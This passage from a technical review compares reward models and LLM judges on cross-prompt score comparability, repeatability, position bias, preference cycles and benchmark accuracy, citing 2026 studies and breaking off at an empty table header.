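The reason is that centring also removes real differences in quality. Small models do well on an easy prompt, so the reference average is high and an excellent answer scores only slightly above it. On a prompt that small models handle badly, a mediocre answer scores far above the reference average. After centring, 28 to 91 more of the 454 selected responses came from the third of prompts with the worst-rated answers. Subtracting only part of the average didn't help either. When the team chose the fraction using half of the prompts, the best fraction was zero in all but one case, where it was a tenth.

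Results on other material mostly agree. On IFEval, a set of prompts whose instructions a program can check, centring lowered the share of selected responses that followed the instructions by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries, centring clearly reduced the key content in the selected summaries for four of the six models.

The raw score differences between prompts carry more signal than noise, but they are still the weakest part of the score. Sorting the HelpSteer responses by their human ratings would give an average of 3.73. If a developer kept each reward model's order within prompts and changed only how many responses to take from each prompt, the best choice would raise the selection's average by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the order within prompts as well would add only about 0.05. These figures overstate the possible gain because the best choice benefits from single-rater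 ratings that are high by chance, but the first gain is still much larger than the second.

Errors between prompts can also distort a ranking of chatbots. In another test, five chatbots each answered a different set of prompts, and the team ranked them by average score. The team did this for 20 different assignments of prompt sets to chatbots. Four of the twelve reward models always gave the same ranking as when all five chatbots answered every prompt. Three gave a different ranking in more than half of the assignments. Centring did not clearly improve the results.

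Supervising a reward model with each prompt's average rating works better than subtraction. In the earlier training experiment, the model selected better responses from a pool when its loss included these averages. A further control shuffled the averages among the prompts. The model with the correct averages beat the shuffled version by 0.11 points at 1.7 billion parameters and by 0.12 at 0.6 billion, so the gain comes from the information in the averages and not from the extra term in the loss.

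It is still unclear how much a model gains from training on better-filtered data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained policies on data filtered with raw scores and with centred scores, and each policy won about half of its comparisons with the starting model. The judges often reversed their verdicts when the answers swapped places, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

### Whether a judge's "7 out of 10" means the same on different prompts

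The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the offset of each prompt's scores, but a generative judge is given a scale in its instructions and could in principle apply it the same way to every prompt. Landesberg (2026) examined such scores in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5 scored four responses to each prompt from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared the scores with reference labels from an earlier project.

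Differences between prompts accounted for 74 percent of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81 percent of the variance in the reference labels. The correlation between scores and labels was 0.47 over all responses but only 0.27 within prompts. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.53 between the prompts' average scores and their average labels. GPT-5 was therefore better at recognizing which prompts got good answers than at distinguishing between answers to the same prompt. But its average scores account for little more than a quarter of the variance in the average labels, so two responses with a score of 70 on different prompts can easily have quite different labels.

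There are two reasons for caution. Landesberg takes the reference labels as given, but they may themselves be inconsistent between prompts. The four responses to each prompt also came from closely related models, two of them from the same model with the same instructions. This similarity leaves little variance within prompts, which raises the share of variance between prompts.

The judge, GPT-5, also gave only about 20 different scores, and 67 percent of pairs tied when it scored the responses separately. As a result, best-of-4 selection achieved only 21 percent of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have brought. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 which response was better cut ties from 60 to 4 percent and raised the equivalent share of the possible improvement from 21 to 61 percent. However, these pairwise verdicts can't be pooled across prompts.

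The open judges that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested bunch their ratings even more. When prompted for a digit from 1 to 5, they gave 5 the highest probability for 55 to 77 percent of HelpSteer2 responses, so a 5 covers a wide range of quality on any prompt. The team averaged the five digits, weighted by their probabilities, which restores some of the detail.

### A tournament with a shared rubric

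*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) combines pairwise judging, which gives fine distinctions within a prompt, with absolute grading, which gives a rough common scale. The researchers worked at Cohere, which sells software for sorting search results, and they tested the method on the relevance of documents to search queries, not on chat responses. A query corresponds to a prompt here, and a document to a response.

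The method first runs a tournament among the documents for each query. A generative judge reads ten documents at a time and scores each from −5 to 5. The method uses only the differences between these scores, which it converts into preference probabilities. After many rounds with different sets of ten, it fits a Bradley-Terry score θ to each document. Like a reward model's scores, the θ values have an arbitrary offset for each query.

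In the second step, the judge answers five yes/no questions about each document. The questions are the same for all queries and get steadily harder to pass.

The third step comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who sit tests. It estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each person, and so puts everyone who answered the same questions on one scale. Here the documents take the test. The probability that a document passes a criterion is

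P(yes) = σ(γ · (τ · θ + α − β))

Each criterion has a difficulty β and a sharpness γ that are the same for every query, and each query has its own offset α and scale τ. All four are fitted to match the judge's yes/no answers as closely as possible, and the document's calibrated score is then τ · θ + α.

Suppose the best document for each of two queries has a tournament score of 2, and both queries have a scale of 1. The documents for the first query pass many criteria, which gives it an offset of −1, while those for the second pass few, which gives it an offset of −4. The calibrated scores are then 1 and −2. With the difficulties and sharpness values that Schmidt and colleagues estimated, the two documents have these chances of passing:

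| Criterion | Difficulty β | Chance at score 1 | Chance at score −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the topic of the query | −2.57 | 98% | 66% |
| Has specific, useful information | −2.00 | 96% | 50% |
| Discusses the particular thing asked about | −0.25 | 76% | 16% |
| Answers the question directly | 0.71 | 58% | 4% |
| Treats the topic in depth | 4.12 | 10% | 1% |

The tournament alone would have rated these two documents as equal. The scale τ also corrects for differences in scale between queries, which centring does not. For the middle 90 percent of queries, τ ranged from 0.86 to 2.72, so a one-point gap in the tournament represented a difference about three times as large on some queries as on others.

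To test the result, 46 paid annotators graded 2,268 documents without seeing any scores. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 with the tournament scores to 0.795 after calibration. For single documents pooled over all queries, the correlation rose from 0.64–0.69 to 0.75–0.83, depending on the collection.

Schmidt and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual rates. If the formula predicts a 30 percent chance of passing for a group of documents, about 30 percent of them should pass. The formula reduced the error from 0.371 to 0.017. That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the baseline treats tournament scores as if they already had a common scale, and because the error is measured against the judge's own answers, to which the team had fitted the formula.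 Against the human grades, the error was 0.054, which is still small. However, the annotators answered questions that deliberately resembled the rubric, so the grades can be used to test whether people and the judge apply similar criteria similarly, but not whether those criteria are the right ones.

The rubric provides the common scale, and the tournament breaks ties. Counting passed criteria distinguished search systems about as often as the full method did. But many documents get the same count, and three other language models usually chose the full method's top ten documents over the top ten by count. Calibration can't correct a mistake in the tournament, because applying an offset and a positive scale to a query's scores doesn't change the order of its documents.

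Schmidt and colleagues suggest that a shared rubric could calibrate chatbot comparisons in the same way. Finding the criteria would be harder. "Answers the question directly" applies to almost any search query but is little help in judging a poem, and criteria that suit both poems and tax advice may be too vague for a judge to apply consistently.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

Another remedy is to add comparisons between responses to different prompts to the training data. Sun and colleagues studied such comparisons mainly for their effect on label accuracy. They assume that annotators make fewer mistakes when two responses differ more in quality, so many labels will be wrong if the responses to a prompt vary little. In one of their examples, annotators label 67 percent of pairs correctly, and doubling the spread of quality raises this to 78 percent. Responses to different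 prompts differ more in quality on average, because average quality also varies from prompt to prompt. Under fairly general assumptions, they prove that such pairs get more accurate labels.

The experiments used six language models, two datasets of helpful and harmless conversations, and 40,000 comparisons per run. Reward models trained on comparisons between random responses to different prompts chose better responses in best-of-n than those trained on the usual pairs of responses to the same prompt. The advantage was largest when the two responses in each usual pair were similar in quality. It mostly disappeared when each usual pair consisted of the best and worst of ten responses.

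This is good evidence that such comparisons make efficient training data, but little evidence about whether the resulting scores are comparable across prompts. The experiments measured success by best-of-n, so they never checked whether equal scores on different prompts meant equal quality. The annotator was also an existing reward model with simulated errors. It can compare any two responses because it gives each a number, and if its scores contain arbitrary offsets, the new reward model will learn them. The experiments don't show how consistently people could make such comparisons.

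### Ordinal quality levels

Ordinal labels, such as bad, normal and good, have an order but no fixed distance between them. They help make scores comparable across prompts only if they describe single responses. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses ordinal labels for how strongly an annotator prefers one response to another. Its model learns from the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so an offset shared by all of a prompt's scores cancels out, as it does with ordinary preferences.

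*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* labels single responses on a scale from 1 to 9, where 1 to 3 is bad, 4 to 6 is normal and 7 to 9 is good. Experts picked 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses to various prompts. A version of the model trained only on preferences scored most of the good ones above 5 and most of the bad ones below 5. Training with the quality labels as well moved the scores largely into the top and bottom bands. Calibration error on a standard benchmark was 26.7 percent for the language model before this training, 10.6 percent after training on preferences and 5.2 percent after training on both preferences and labels. These results are encouraging, but clearly good and clearly bad responses are the easiest to score. The test with them doesn't show whether a 6 on one prompt is as good as a 6 on another, which a developer who filters data needs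 to know.

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) takes its levels from real conversations. A language model read users' follow-up messages and sorted them into five levels of satisfaction, from outright rejection to explicit approval. The team dropped the neutral level, which left 186,000 examples with labels from 1 to 4. The reward model estimates the probability that a response's label is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. Peng and colleagues report that these scores are much better than those of conventional reward models at predicting whether a user will react positively or negatively, even though each example comes from a different conversation.

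WildReward did not keep that advantage on HelpSteer. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used it to filter the HelpSteer pool, the selected responses had an average rating of 3.24, which is within the range of the six main reward models. This may be because satisfaction and rated helpfulness are different targets. Users in the original conversations seldom praised an answer, and some complained about justified refusals, a problem that Peng and colleagues tried to correct in their data.

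## Studies that repeat the same judgement

A verdict is hard to rely on if a second run might reverse it. Researchers check for this in four ways, and papers often call all of them "consistency". In the earlier example, GPT-4 compared Vicuna's and LLaMA's answers about bond purchases. A researcher could send GPT-4 the identical prompt again, which is the only one of the four checks that tests reproducibility in the strict sense. They could also swap the two answers or reword the prompt without changing its meaning. With a third answer, they could look for a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

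### What a scalar reward model rules out

A scalar reward model has no sampling noise because it returns only a number. It judges one response at a time, so neither response in a pair comes first and there are no order effects. It also can't produce cycles, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A must score higher than C.

| Grader | Identical prompt again | Responses swapped | Cycles |
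|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Rounding differences only | No effect | Impossible |
| Pointwise generative judge | Sampled text can change the score | No effect | Impossible within one set of scores |
| Pairwise model that returns only a number | Rounding differences only | Can change the verdict | Possible |
| Pairwise generative judge | Sampled text can change the verdict | Can change the verdict | Possible |

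Rewording the prompt can change the verdict of any of these graders.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight "typed decision models", the kind in the third row, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of options and write no text. On 439 questions with two responses each, six of the eight repeated more than 99.7 percent of their verdicts when given the identical prompt again. Yet all eight showed position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of its place in the prompt, despite instructions to ignore the order. Swapping the responses changed the worst model's verdicts 24 percentage points more often than rerunning the same prompt did. Asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities removes this bias, because each response then appears once in each place. It changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8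 percentage points.

### Fifty runs of the same comparison

For judges that write text, the most detailed rerun data come from two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested them on responses to 29 tasks from ten categories, including coding, math and ethics. Each task had one response from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, which were usually good, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 respectively. Each judge compared each pair 50 times at the default temperature of 1 and answered A, B or tie.

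The flip rate is the share of runs that depart from the most frequent verdict. If 43 of 50 runs favour A, the flip rate is 14 percent. It averaged 13.6 percent across both judges, but the medians were only 4 and 6 percent. Most of the instability came from a minority of tasks. Each judge had flip rates above 20 percent on eight of the 29 tasks. The highest was 56 percent, which is possible because, with three verdicts, the most frequent one can account for less than half of the runs.

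Two runs of the same judge disagree more often than its flip rate. If a judge picks A in 80 percent of runs and B in the rest, its flip rate is 20 percent, but two runs differ 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Yagubyan's figures for each task imply that two runs would disagree on at least 18 percent of tasks on average.

These numbers can reflect position bias as well as sampling noise, because the order of the responses was random in every run. A judge that always picked the first response would have a flip rate near 50 percent. At temperature 0, the average flip rates fell to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini, but one task still reached 50 percent. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to rounding and batch processing on OpenAI's servers, but position bias explains the task at 50 percent at least as well.

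The study's measure of position bias is also unclear. A was GPT-4o-mini's most frequent choice on 21 of the 29 tasks, which Yagubyan interprets as a preference for the first response. But A was the label for GPT-4o-mini's own response, so the judge may have favoured its own writing instead.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give cleaner figures for a larger set of judges. They ran 17 judges three to five times on each pair at temperature 0 and tested order separately. On average, 3 percent of runs differed from the judge's most frequent verdict on MT-Bench, and 5 percent did on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's figure on MT-Bench was 2.5 percent, close to what Yagubyan found at temperature 0.

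Lukassen and colleagues also sent the 439 questions twice to newer judges. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash repeated 96 to 98 percent of their verdicts, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B repeated about 91 percent. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o repeated 95 to 96 percent on the same questions. So newer judges are not clearly more consistent when asked the same question twice, and the high flip rates in Yagubyan's study are probably due largely to the closely matched pairs and the high temperature.

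### Winners without a gap in scores

Yagubyan also had both judges score every response on its own, 50 times each. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average scores of the two responses to a task differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Repeated scores for the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.6. In direct comparisons, the judges still often picked the same winner nearly every time. Yagubyan concludes that pairwise verdicts can overstate small or nonexistent differences in quality.

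That is possible, but scores above 9 leave little room to express a difference, so a side-by-side comparison may pick up real differences that the scores don't show. Landesberg's experiment with GPT-5 gives some support to this explanation, since pairwise verdicts broke most of the ties and led to better selections. Yagubyan had no human labels for these tasks, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

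### Majority voting

Evaluators usually reduce sampling noise by running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict. Yagubyan drew random subsets of the 50 runs and checked how often their majority matched that of all 50. A single run matched 86.6 percent of the time, three runs about 90 percent, and 11 runs 95 percent. On the 15 least stable tasks, reaching 90 percent took 15 runs, and reaching 95 percent took more than 50.

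The difference follows from simple probability. If a judge picks A in 80 percent of runs, the majority of three independent runs is A about 90 percent of the time, and with 11 runs this rises to 99 percent. If the judge picks A in only 54 percent of runs, the majority is A 61 percent of the time with 11 runs and about 72 percent with 51. Such a judge has hardly any preference, and the nearly even split of votes is more informative than the winner.

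Voting increases the number of calls that pairwise judging requires. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, so 11 votes on each pair take 1,320 calls. Voting also makes a verdict more stable but not more accurate, because it settles on the judge's most frequent verdict. If every run shows the responses in the same order, voting does not remove position bias. Voting is pointless for a scalar reward model because every run returns nearly the same number.

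### Rounding differences

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers usually process several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a model may give the same result whenever it processes the same batch, but a different one when the request is in another batch. A customer of a commercial service can't control which other requests arrive at the same time.

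*Factorized Context Attention* (2026) reports how batch size affected the scores that Qwen3-4B, a small language model, gave to the answer options for 225 questions. Processing eight texts at a time instead of one changed the option scores by a median of 0.25 and a maximum of 1.75. This changed the chosen answer on five or six questions, depending on the method. In a check on 11 questions, repeating the same batch reproduced every score exactly.

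Qwen3-4B is not a reward model, so the size of these shifts may not carry over. Part of their size comes from the bfloat16 number format, which stores numbers around 20 in steps of 0.125 but numbers between 1 and 2 in steps of about 0.008. In best-of-n, a small shift in reward changes which candidate is picked only if the top candidates have almost the same score, and then the choice between them makes little difference as measured by the model's own scores.

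Rounding is a bigger problem for generative judges. If two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the judge writes, and all later text depends on that choice. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarizes tests on competition math with 12 combinations of hardware and batch settings. Accuracy varied by up to 9 percent even though the models always chose the most likely token. The reasoning models' outputs diverged within about 100 tokens on nearly every problem.

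Both kinds of grader can be made more reproducible. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that a more precise number format usually reduced variation in accuracy between setups, though not always when the models sampled their text at random. Engineers can also write software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, which slows matrix multiplication by about 20 percent.

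### Downloaded weights and hosted judges

Anyone who downloads the weights of a scalar reward model or generative judge can rerun an old judgement years later with the same weights, software, number format and batch size. Downloadable weights don't guarantee repeatable judgements if someone else runs the model. Norman and colleagues used DeepSeek V3.2, which has downloadable weights, through a hosting service. At temperature 0, its verdict differed from its most frequent one in 4 percent of runs on MT-Bench and 6 percent on JudgeBench. For Claude Opus 4.6, whose weights are not public, the figure was only 1 to 2 percent.

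Norman and colleagues warn that providers update hosted models, sometimes without announcing it. They describe their own results, from five weeks in March and April 2026, as a snapshot, and have not yet repeated the tests to measure how much verdicts drift.

Comparing named versions gives some idea of how an update can change a judge. In Yagubyan's study, the most frequent verdicts of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini agreed on 22 of 29 tasks, so switching to the newer model would have changed about a quarter of these close verdicts. On JudgeBench, chance-adjusted agreement with the correct answers rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4. An upgrade may therefore improve a judge but make its new verdicts incomparable with its old ones. Retraining a scalar reward model has the same effect, but a developer who holds the weights decides when to retrain.

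### Swapping the responses

Norman and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two responses changed the verdict on 10 percent of pairs on MT-Bench and 17 percent on JudgeBench, averaged over the 17 judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 changed their verdicts on only about 2 percent of JudgeBench pairs. Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 37 percent, even though it was the most consistent judge when the same prompt was rerun. Its agreement with the correct answers was also among the lowest, at 0.29 compared with 0.88 for Opus 4.6.

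The strongest recent judges do better than older ones in this test. Lukassen and colleagues subtracted the share of verdicts that change on a plain rerun from the share that change after a swap. The difference was at most 6 percentage points for their five judges from 2026, but 21 and 37 points for the two from 2024.

Swapping the order of two responses changes verdicts much more often when the responses are closely matched. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four language models summarize 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. They held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, because judges otherwise tended to pick the longer one. Four judges then had to pick a winner from each pair in both orders. Between 24 and 53 percent of verdicts changed with the order, depending on the judge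 and the prompt's layout.

The direction of the bias depended on whether the article came before or after the summaries in the prompt. With the article before them, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders on 52 percent of pairs, and whichever came second on 1 percent. With the article after them, it favoured the second position on 26 percent of pairs and the first on 7 percent. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

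Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on the order in which the summaries appear when they can't tell which is better. This is plausible, though the pairs with changed verdicts were hardly more similar in wording or structure than the rest. The judges they tested were also weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which might handle such close pairs differently.

Position bias can also vary by task for a single judge. On MT-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first and second positions almost equally often. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on SummEval, a collection of news summaries, and found 908 pairs where the verdict depended on the order. In 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second, and in one it chose whichever came first.

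In the study by Zarei and colleagues, allowing ties often made judges less consistent. Judges gave conflicting verdicts across the two orders more often in six of the eight combinations, partly because they declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. Allowing ties worked better when judges also wrote an analysis of each summary under four criteria, such as fluency, before comparing the summaries on each criterion. Together, the two changes reduced order disagreement by 44 to 65 percent compared with criterion-by-criterion judging without either change. However, most of the consistent verdicts were ties, so the same summary won in both orders in only 9 to 29 percent of comparisons. Ties are reasonable for nearly equal summaries, but they are of little help to a developer who needs a ranking.

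### Rewording the prompt

Yagubyan also tried a second version of the judge's instructions on ten tasks. The most frequent verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of these tasks were close to a tie, so their verdicts could have changed by chance. The new version also told the judge to think step by step, so it differed in more than wording.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) rewords the user's request instead, which allows a direct comparison with scalar reward models. The benchmark has 1,097 sets of four responses with similar content but different styles. One set explains armed robbery in four ways, from a terse legal definition to a long, chatty explanation. For each response, Zhou and Li had a language model write a request that it fits best. For example, someone drafting legal documents needs the terse definition, while someone preparing a workshop for teenagers needs the chatty explanation.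 Zhou and Li then added two rewordings of each request.

A grader is consistent in this test if it ranks all four responses in the same order under all three wordings. The listwise judges in the table read all four responses at once and write out a ranking, while the pointwise judges give each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

| Grader | Correct in pairs | Same order under all wordings | Best of four correct |
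|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar, 8 billion parameters | 69.97% | 57.95% | 49.16% |
| Qwen3, listwise, 235 billion parameters | 69.77% | 16.34% | 49.27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, listwise | 67.83% | 10.08% | 46.75% |
| Qwen3, pointwise, 235 billion parameters | 58.08% | 40.01% | 34.61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, pointwise | 52.51% | 42.26% | 29.15% |

The small scalar reward model and the much larger listwise judge are equally accurate, but the scalar model keeps its ranking more than three times as often. The comparison exaggerates the effect of rewording, because Zhou and Li shuffled the responses before each listwise ranking. Some of the listwise judges' instability is position bias, which can't affect a scalar model. The measure is also strict, since swapping the two worst responses counts as a failure and random rankings would pass only once in 576 cases.

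The design of a scalar reward model does not guarantee that its rankings stay the same under rewording. Even Skywork's model changed its ranking in 42 percent of cases. Of the eight scalar models in the study, seven were consistent in 49 to 60 percent of cases, and the eighth was consistent in only 0.6 percent.

The study also includes graders that were relatively consistent but often wrong. Two language models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, kept their rankings in 56 and 59 percent of cases, about as often as the better scalar models. But they picked the fitting response in only 54 and 55 percent of pairs, and guessing would get 50 percent right.

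### Do ties explain the poor pointwise scores?

Pointwise judges had the lowest accuracy in RMGAP, and tied scores are probably a major reason. Zhou and Li count a pair as correct only if the fitting response gets a strictly higher score, so every tie counts as an error. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was correct on 30 percent of pairs, far below chance. Unless it preferred the wrong response more often than the right one, at least 40 percent of its pairs must have tied.

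A second clue that ties matter comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which reached 44 percent when it gave whole numbers but 67 percent when its score was the log-probability of answering "yes" to whether the response was good. It still saw one response at a time, but a log-probability can take almost any value, so ties should be rare. The prompts for the two methods differ somewhat, and Zhou and Li don't report the number of ties, so it is unknown how much of the difference comes from ties. If each tie should get half credit, ties on 23 percent of pairs would be enough to explain the large Qwen3 judge's whole deficit in pairwise accuracy compared with listwise ranking.

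### Cycles

A judge that gave random verdicts would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible combinations of three verdicts are cycles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found cycles in 21 to 23 percent of triples for GPT-3.5 Turbo, hardly better than chance, and in 4 to 8 percent for GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was highest when all three responses came from chatbots of similar ability. Position bias explains many of the cycles but not all, since some remained in triples where every verdict stayed the same after the order of the responses was swapped.

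Later measurements vary widely. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5 on long answers to questions. Zarei and colleagues found cycles in at most 1.7 percent of triples, but they counted only triples in which each pair had the same winner in both orders. This filter left 117 to 365 of the 800 triples, depending on the judge and layout, and removed those most likely to contain a cycle.

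Low average rates can hide a few very unreliable cases. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested four judges on 30 documents with eight summaries each, or 56 triples of summaries per document. For each judge, between a third and half of the documents had at least one cycle. In the worst case, 17 of the 56 triples were cycles. A sorting method that assumes consistent verdicts could rank that document's summaries quite differently depending on which pairs it compared.

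The definition of inconsistency matters as well. *TrustJudge* (2025) also counts a triple as inconsistent if A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. Such judgements can be sensible, because two differences too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one.

Cycles and other inconsistencies affect benchmarks that compare every chatbot with one fixed opponent. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 chatbots repeatedly, using each one in turn as the opponent, and only a fifth kept the same rank throughout. They recommend comparing every pair of chatbots and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the results. With a correction for length, this raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 95.0 to 96.4 percent. The fitted scores can't contain cycles, but they are a compromise between conflicting verdicts.

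More votes may not remove the conflict either. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether language models' inconsistent choices are random noise around a single ranking. In that case, if A beat B in 60 percent of runs and B beat C in 70 percent, A should beat C in at least 70 percent. On every dataset, all the models violated this rule more than chance would explain. The choices included moral dilemmas, so the result may not apply to verdicts on the quality of responses. If it does, collecting enough votes on each pair could make a cycle more certain instead of breaking it.

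## Controlled comparisons of accuracy

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong, so developers also need to know how often each kind of grader is right. Most published comparisons change several things at once. The more careful ones suggest that having a judge write its reasons before its verdict helps on some tasks and hurts on others, and that a number computed from the network's internal state often ranks responses better than a score the judge writes out.

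### How benchmarks measure accuracy

A preference benchmark consists of prompts with two responses each and a label marking the better one. A scalar reward model scores both responses and gets the pair right if the better response has the higher score. A pairwise judge gets it right by naming the better response.

RewardBench, a widely used benchmark from 2024, has 2,985 pairs in four categories: ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety, and reasoning (math and code). The overall score is the average of the four category scores, so a pair in a small category counts more than a pair in a large one. RM-Bench has about 4,000 pairs that test whether a grader detects small errors and ignores differences in style. PPE Correctness has 2,500 difficult prompts whose answers can be checked objectively.

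Benchmarks also score ties differently. RewardBench gives half a point for a tie, while RMGAP, the benchmark with reworded requests, gives none. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that GPT-4o tied on 17 percent of RewardBench pairs when it rated each response separately from 1 to 9. The tie rule alone could therefore change GPT-4o's accuracy by 8.5 percentage points.

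The source of the labels also matters. People labelled some of RewardBench's difficult chat pairs, and GPT-4 labelled others. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia compared their best reward model with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. Nvidia's model trailed by at most 2.2 points on the subsets with human labels, but by 11 to 19 points on those with GPT-4 labels. The Nvidia team suspects that Skywork's model had learned GPT-4's preferences, because its training data included GPT-4's judgements.

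### Why leaderboards are a poor guide

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, trained graders of both kinds and collected published RM-Bench results for others. As of July 2026, the figures were:

| Grader | Kind | Parameters | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 | Scalar | 8 billion | 64.7% |
| SteerLM-RM | Scalar | 70 billion | 72.2% |
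| Scalar model of Lee and colleagues | Scalar | 4 billion | 75.7% |
| RM-R1 | Generative | 7 billion | 70.2% |
| RM-R1 | Generative | 14 billion | 76.1% |
| J1 | Generative | 8 billion | 73.4% |
| J1 | Generative | 70 billion | 82.7% |
| Generative judge of Lee and colleagues | Generative | 4 billion | 81.3% |

The generative judges do better on the whole, but J1 gains 9 points just from a larger base model. The three scalar models differ by 11 points, and the smallest scores highest, probably because it has a newer base model and different training data. Generative judges also differ widely on JudgeBench. When Norman and colleagues ran tests in spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than Qwen 3 8B.

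Leaderboards also mix graders trained on preference data with general chat models that are only prompted to judge. In October 2024, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 84.0 on RewardBench as a prompted judge, about 10 points below the best scalar reward models. A generative judge that Salesforce had trained from Llama-3.1-70B scored 92.7. Most of the apparent advantage of scalar reward models therefore came from training.

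Computing budgets differ too, since some reported scores for generative judges combine dozens of runs.

### Different training on the same pairs

Nvidia's dataset makes a fairer comparison possible. Three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of each of two responses, chose the better one, recorded how much better it was and explained why. After removing pairs on which annotators disagreed too much, Wang and colleagues had 7,118 pairs with ratings, preferences and written reasons. They trained the same base model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, in several ways:

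| What the model learned to do | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Predict the helpfulness rating of one response | 93.0 |
| Score one response, with Bradley-Terry training that uses the strength of preferences | 92.7 |
| Score one response, with ordinary Bradley-Terry training | 91.5 |
| Name the better of two responses, without reasons | 90.0 |
| Write reasons, then name the better of two responses | 88.1 |

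Regression on ratings and Bradley-Terry training scored almost the same, provided the Bradley-Terry loss was multiplied by the strength of each preference (1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better"). Applying this Bradley-Terry training to the regression model scored 93.7, higher than either method alone. Ratings and preferences appear to carry somewhat different information, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5 percent of cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

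RewardBench can't detect prompt offsets. Nvidia's most accurate Bradley-Terry model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on the benchmark. Nvidia's team recommends the regression model for filtering data by a fixed threshold, even though it is slightly less accurate.

The pairwise judge trained without reasons scored 1.5 points lower than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which is the natural comparison because both learned only which response won, not how strongly it was preferred. Adding written reasons lowered the judge's score by another 1.9 points. The reasons raised accuracy on difficult chat from 80.0 to 82.2 percent but lowered it on math and code from 90.9 to 84.9 percent. The annotators had written about general conversations, so their explanations may have taught the judge little about checking a proof or a program.

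This is evidence against training a judge to copy human explanations from a small dataset. It is weaker evidence against reasoning in general, because the judge was not trained to generate its own reasoning and learn which attempts led to correct verdicts. Training on up to three explanations per pair instead of one raised the score from 86.1 to 88.1.

### Asking the same judge with and without reasons

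Wang, Zhang and Choi kept each judge's weights fixed and varied the number of responses, whether reasons were included, and how they read the verdict. Before writing a score, a judge assigns a probability to every possible score. The usual method takes the most likely score. The alternative averages all the scores, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the judge gives response A a 60 percent chance of a 7 and a 40 percent chance of an 8, while response B has a 60 percent chance of a 7 and a 40 percent chance of a 5. The responses tie if we compare their most likely scores, which are both 7, but A wins if we compare their average scores, which are 7.4 and 6.2.

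Averaging a judge's scores, weighted by their probabilities, was more accurate than taking its most likely score in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt format and test category. When GPT-4o's most likely scores tied, the averages picked the right winner 72 percent of the time. Averaging requires no extra compute, but the developer needs access to the probabilities.

The next table gives RewardBench accuracy with averaging. The judges wrote either a brief explanation before the verdict or no explanation at all.

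| Judge | Scoring one response, with reasons | Scoring one response, no reasons | Naming the better of two, with reasons | Naming the better of two, no reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
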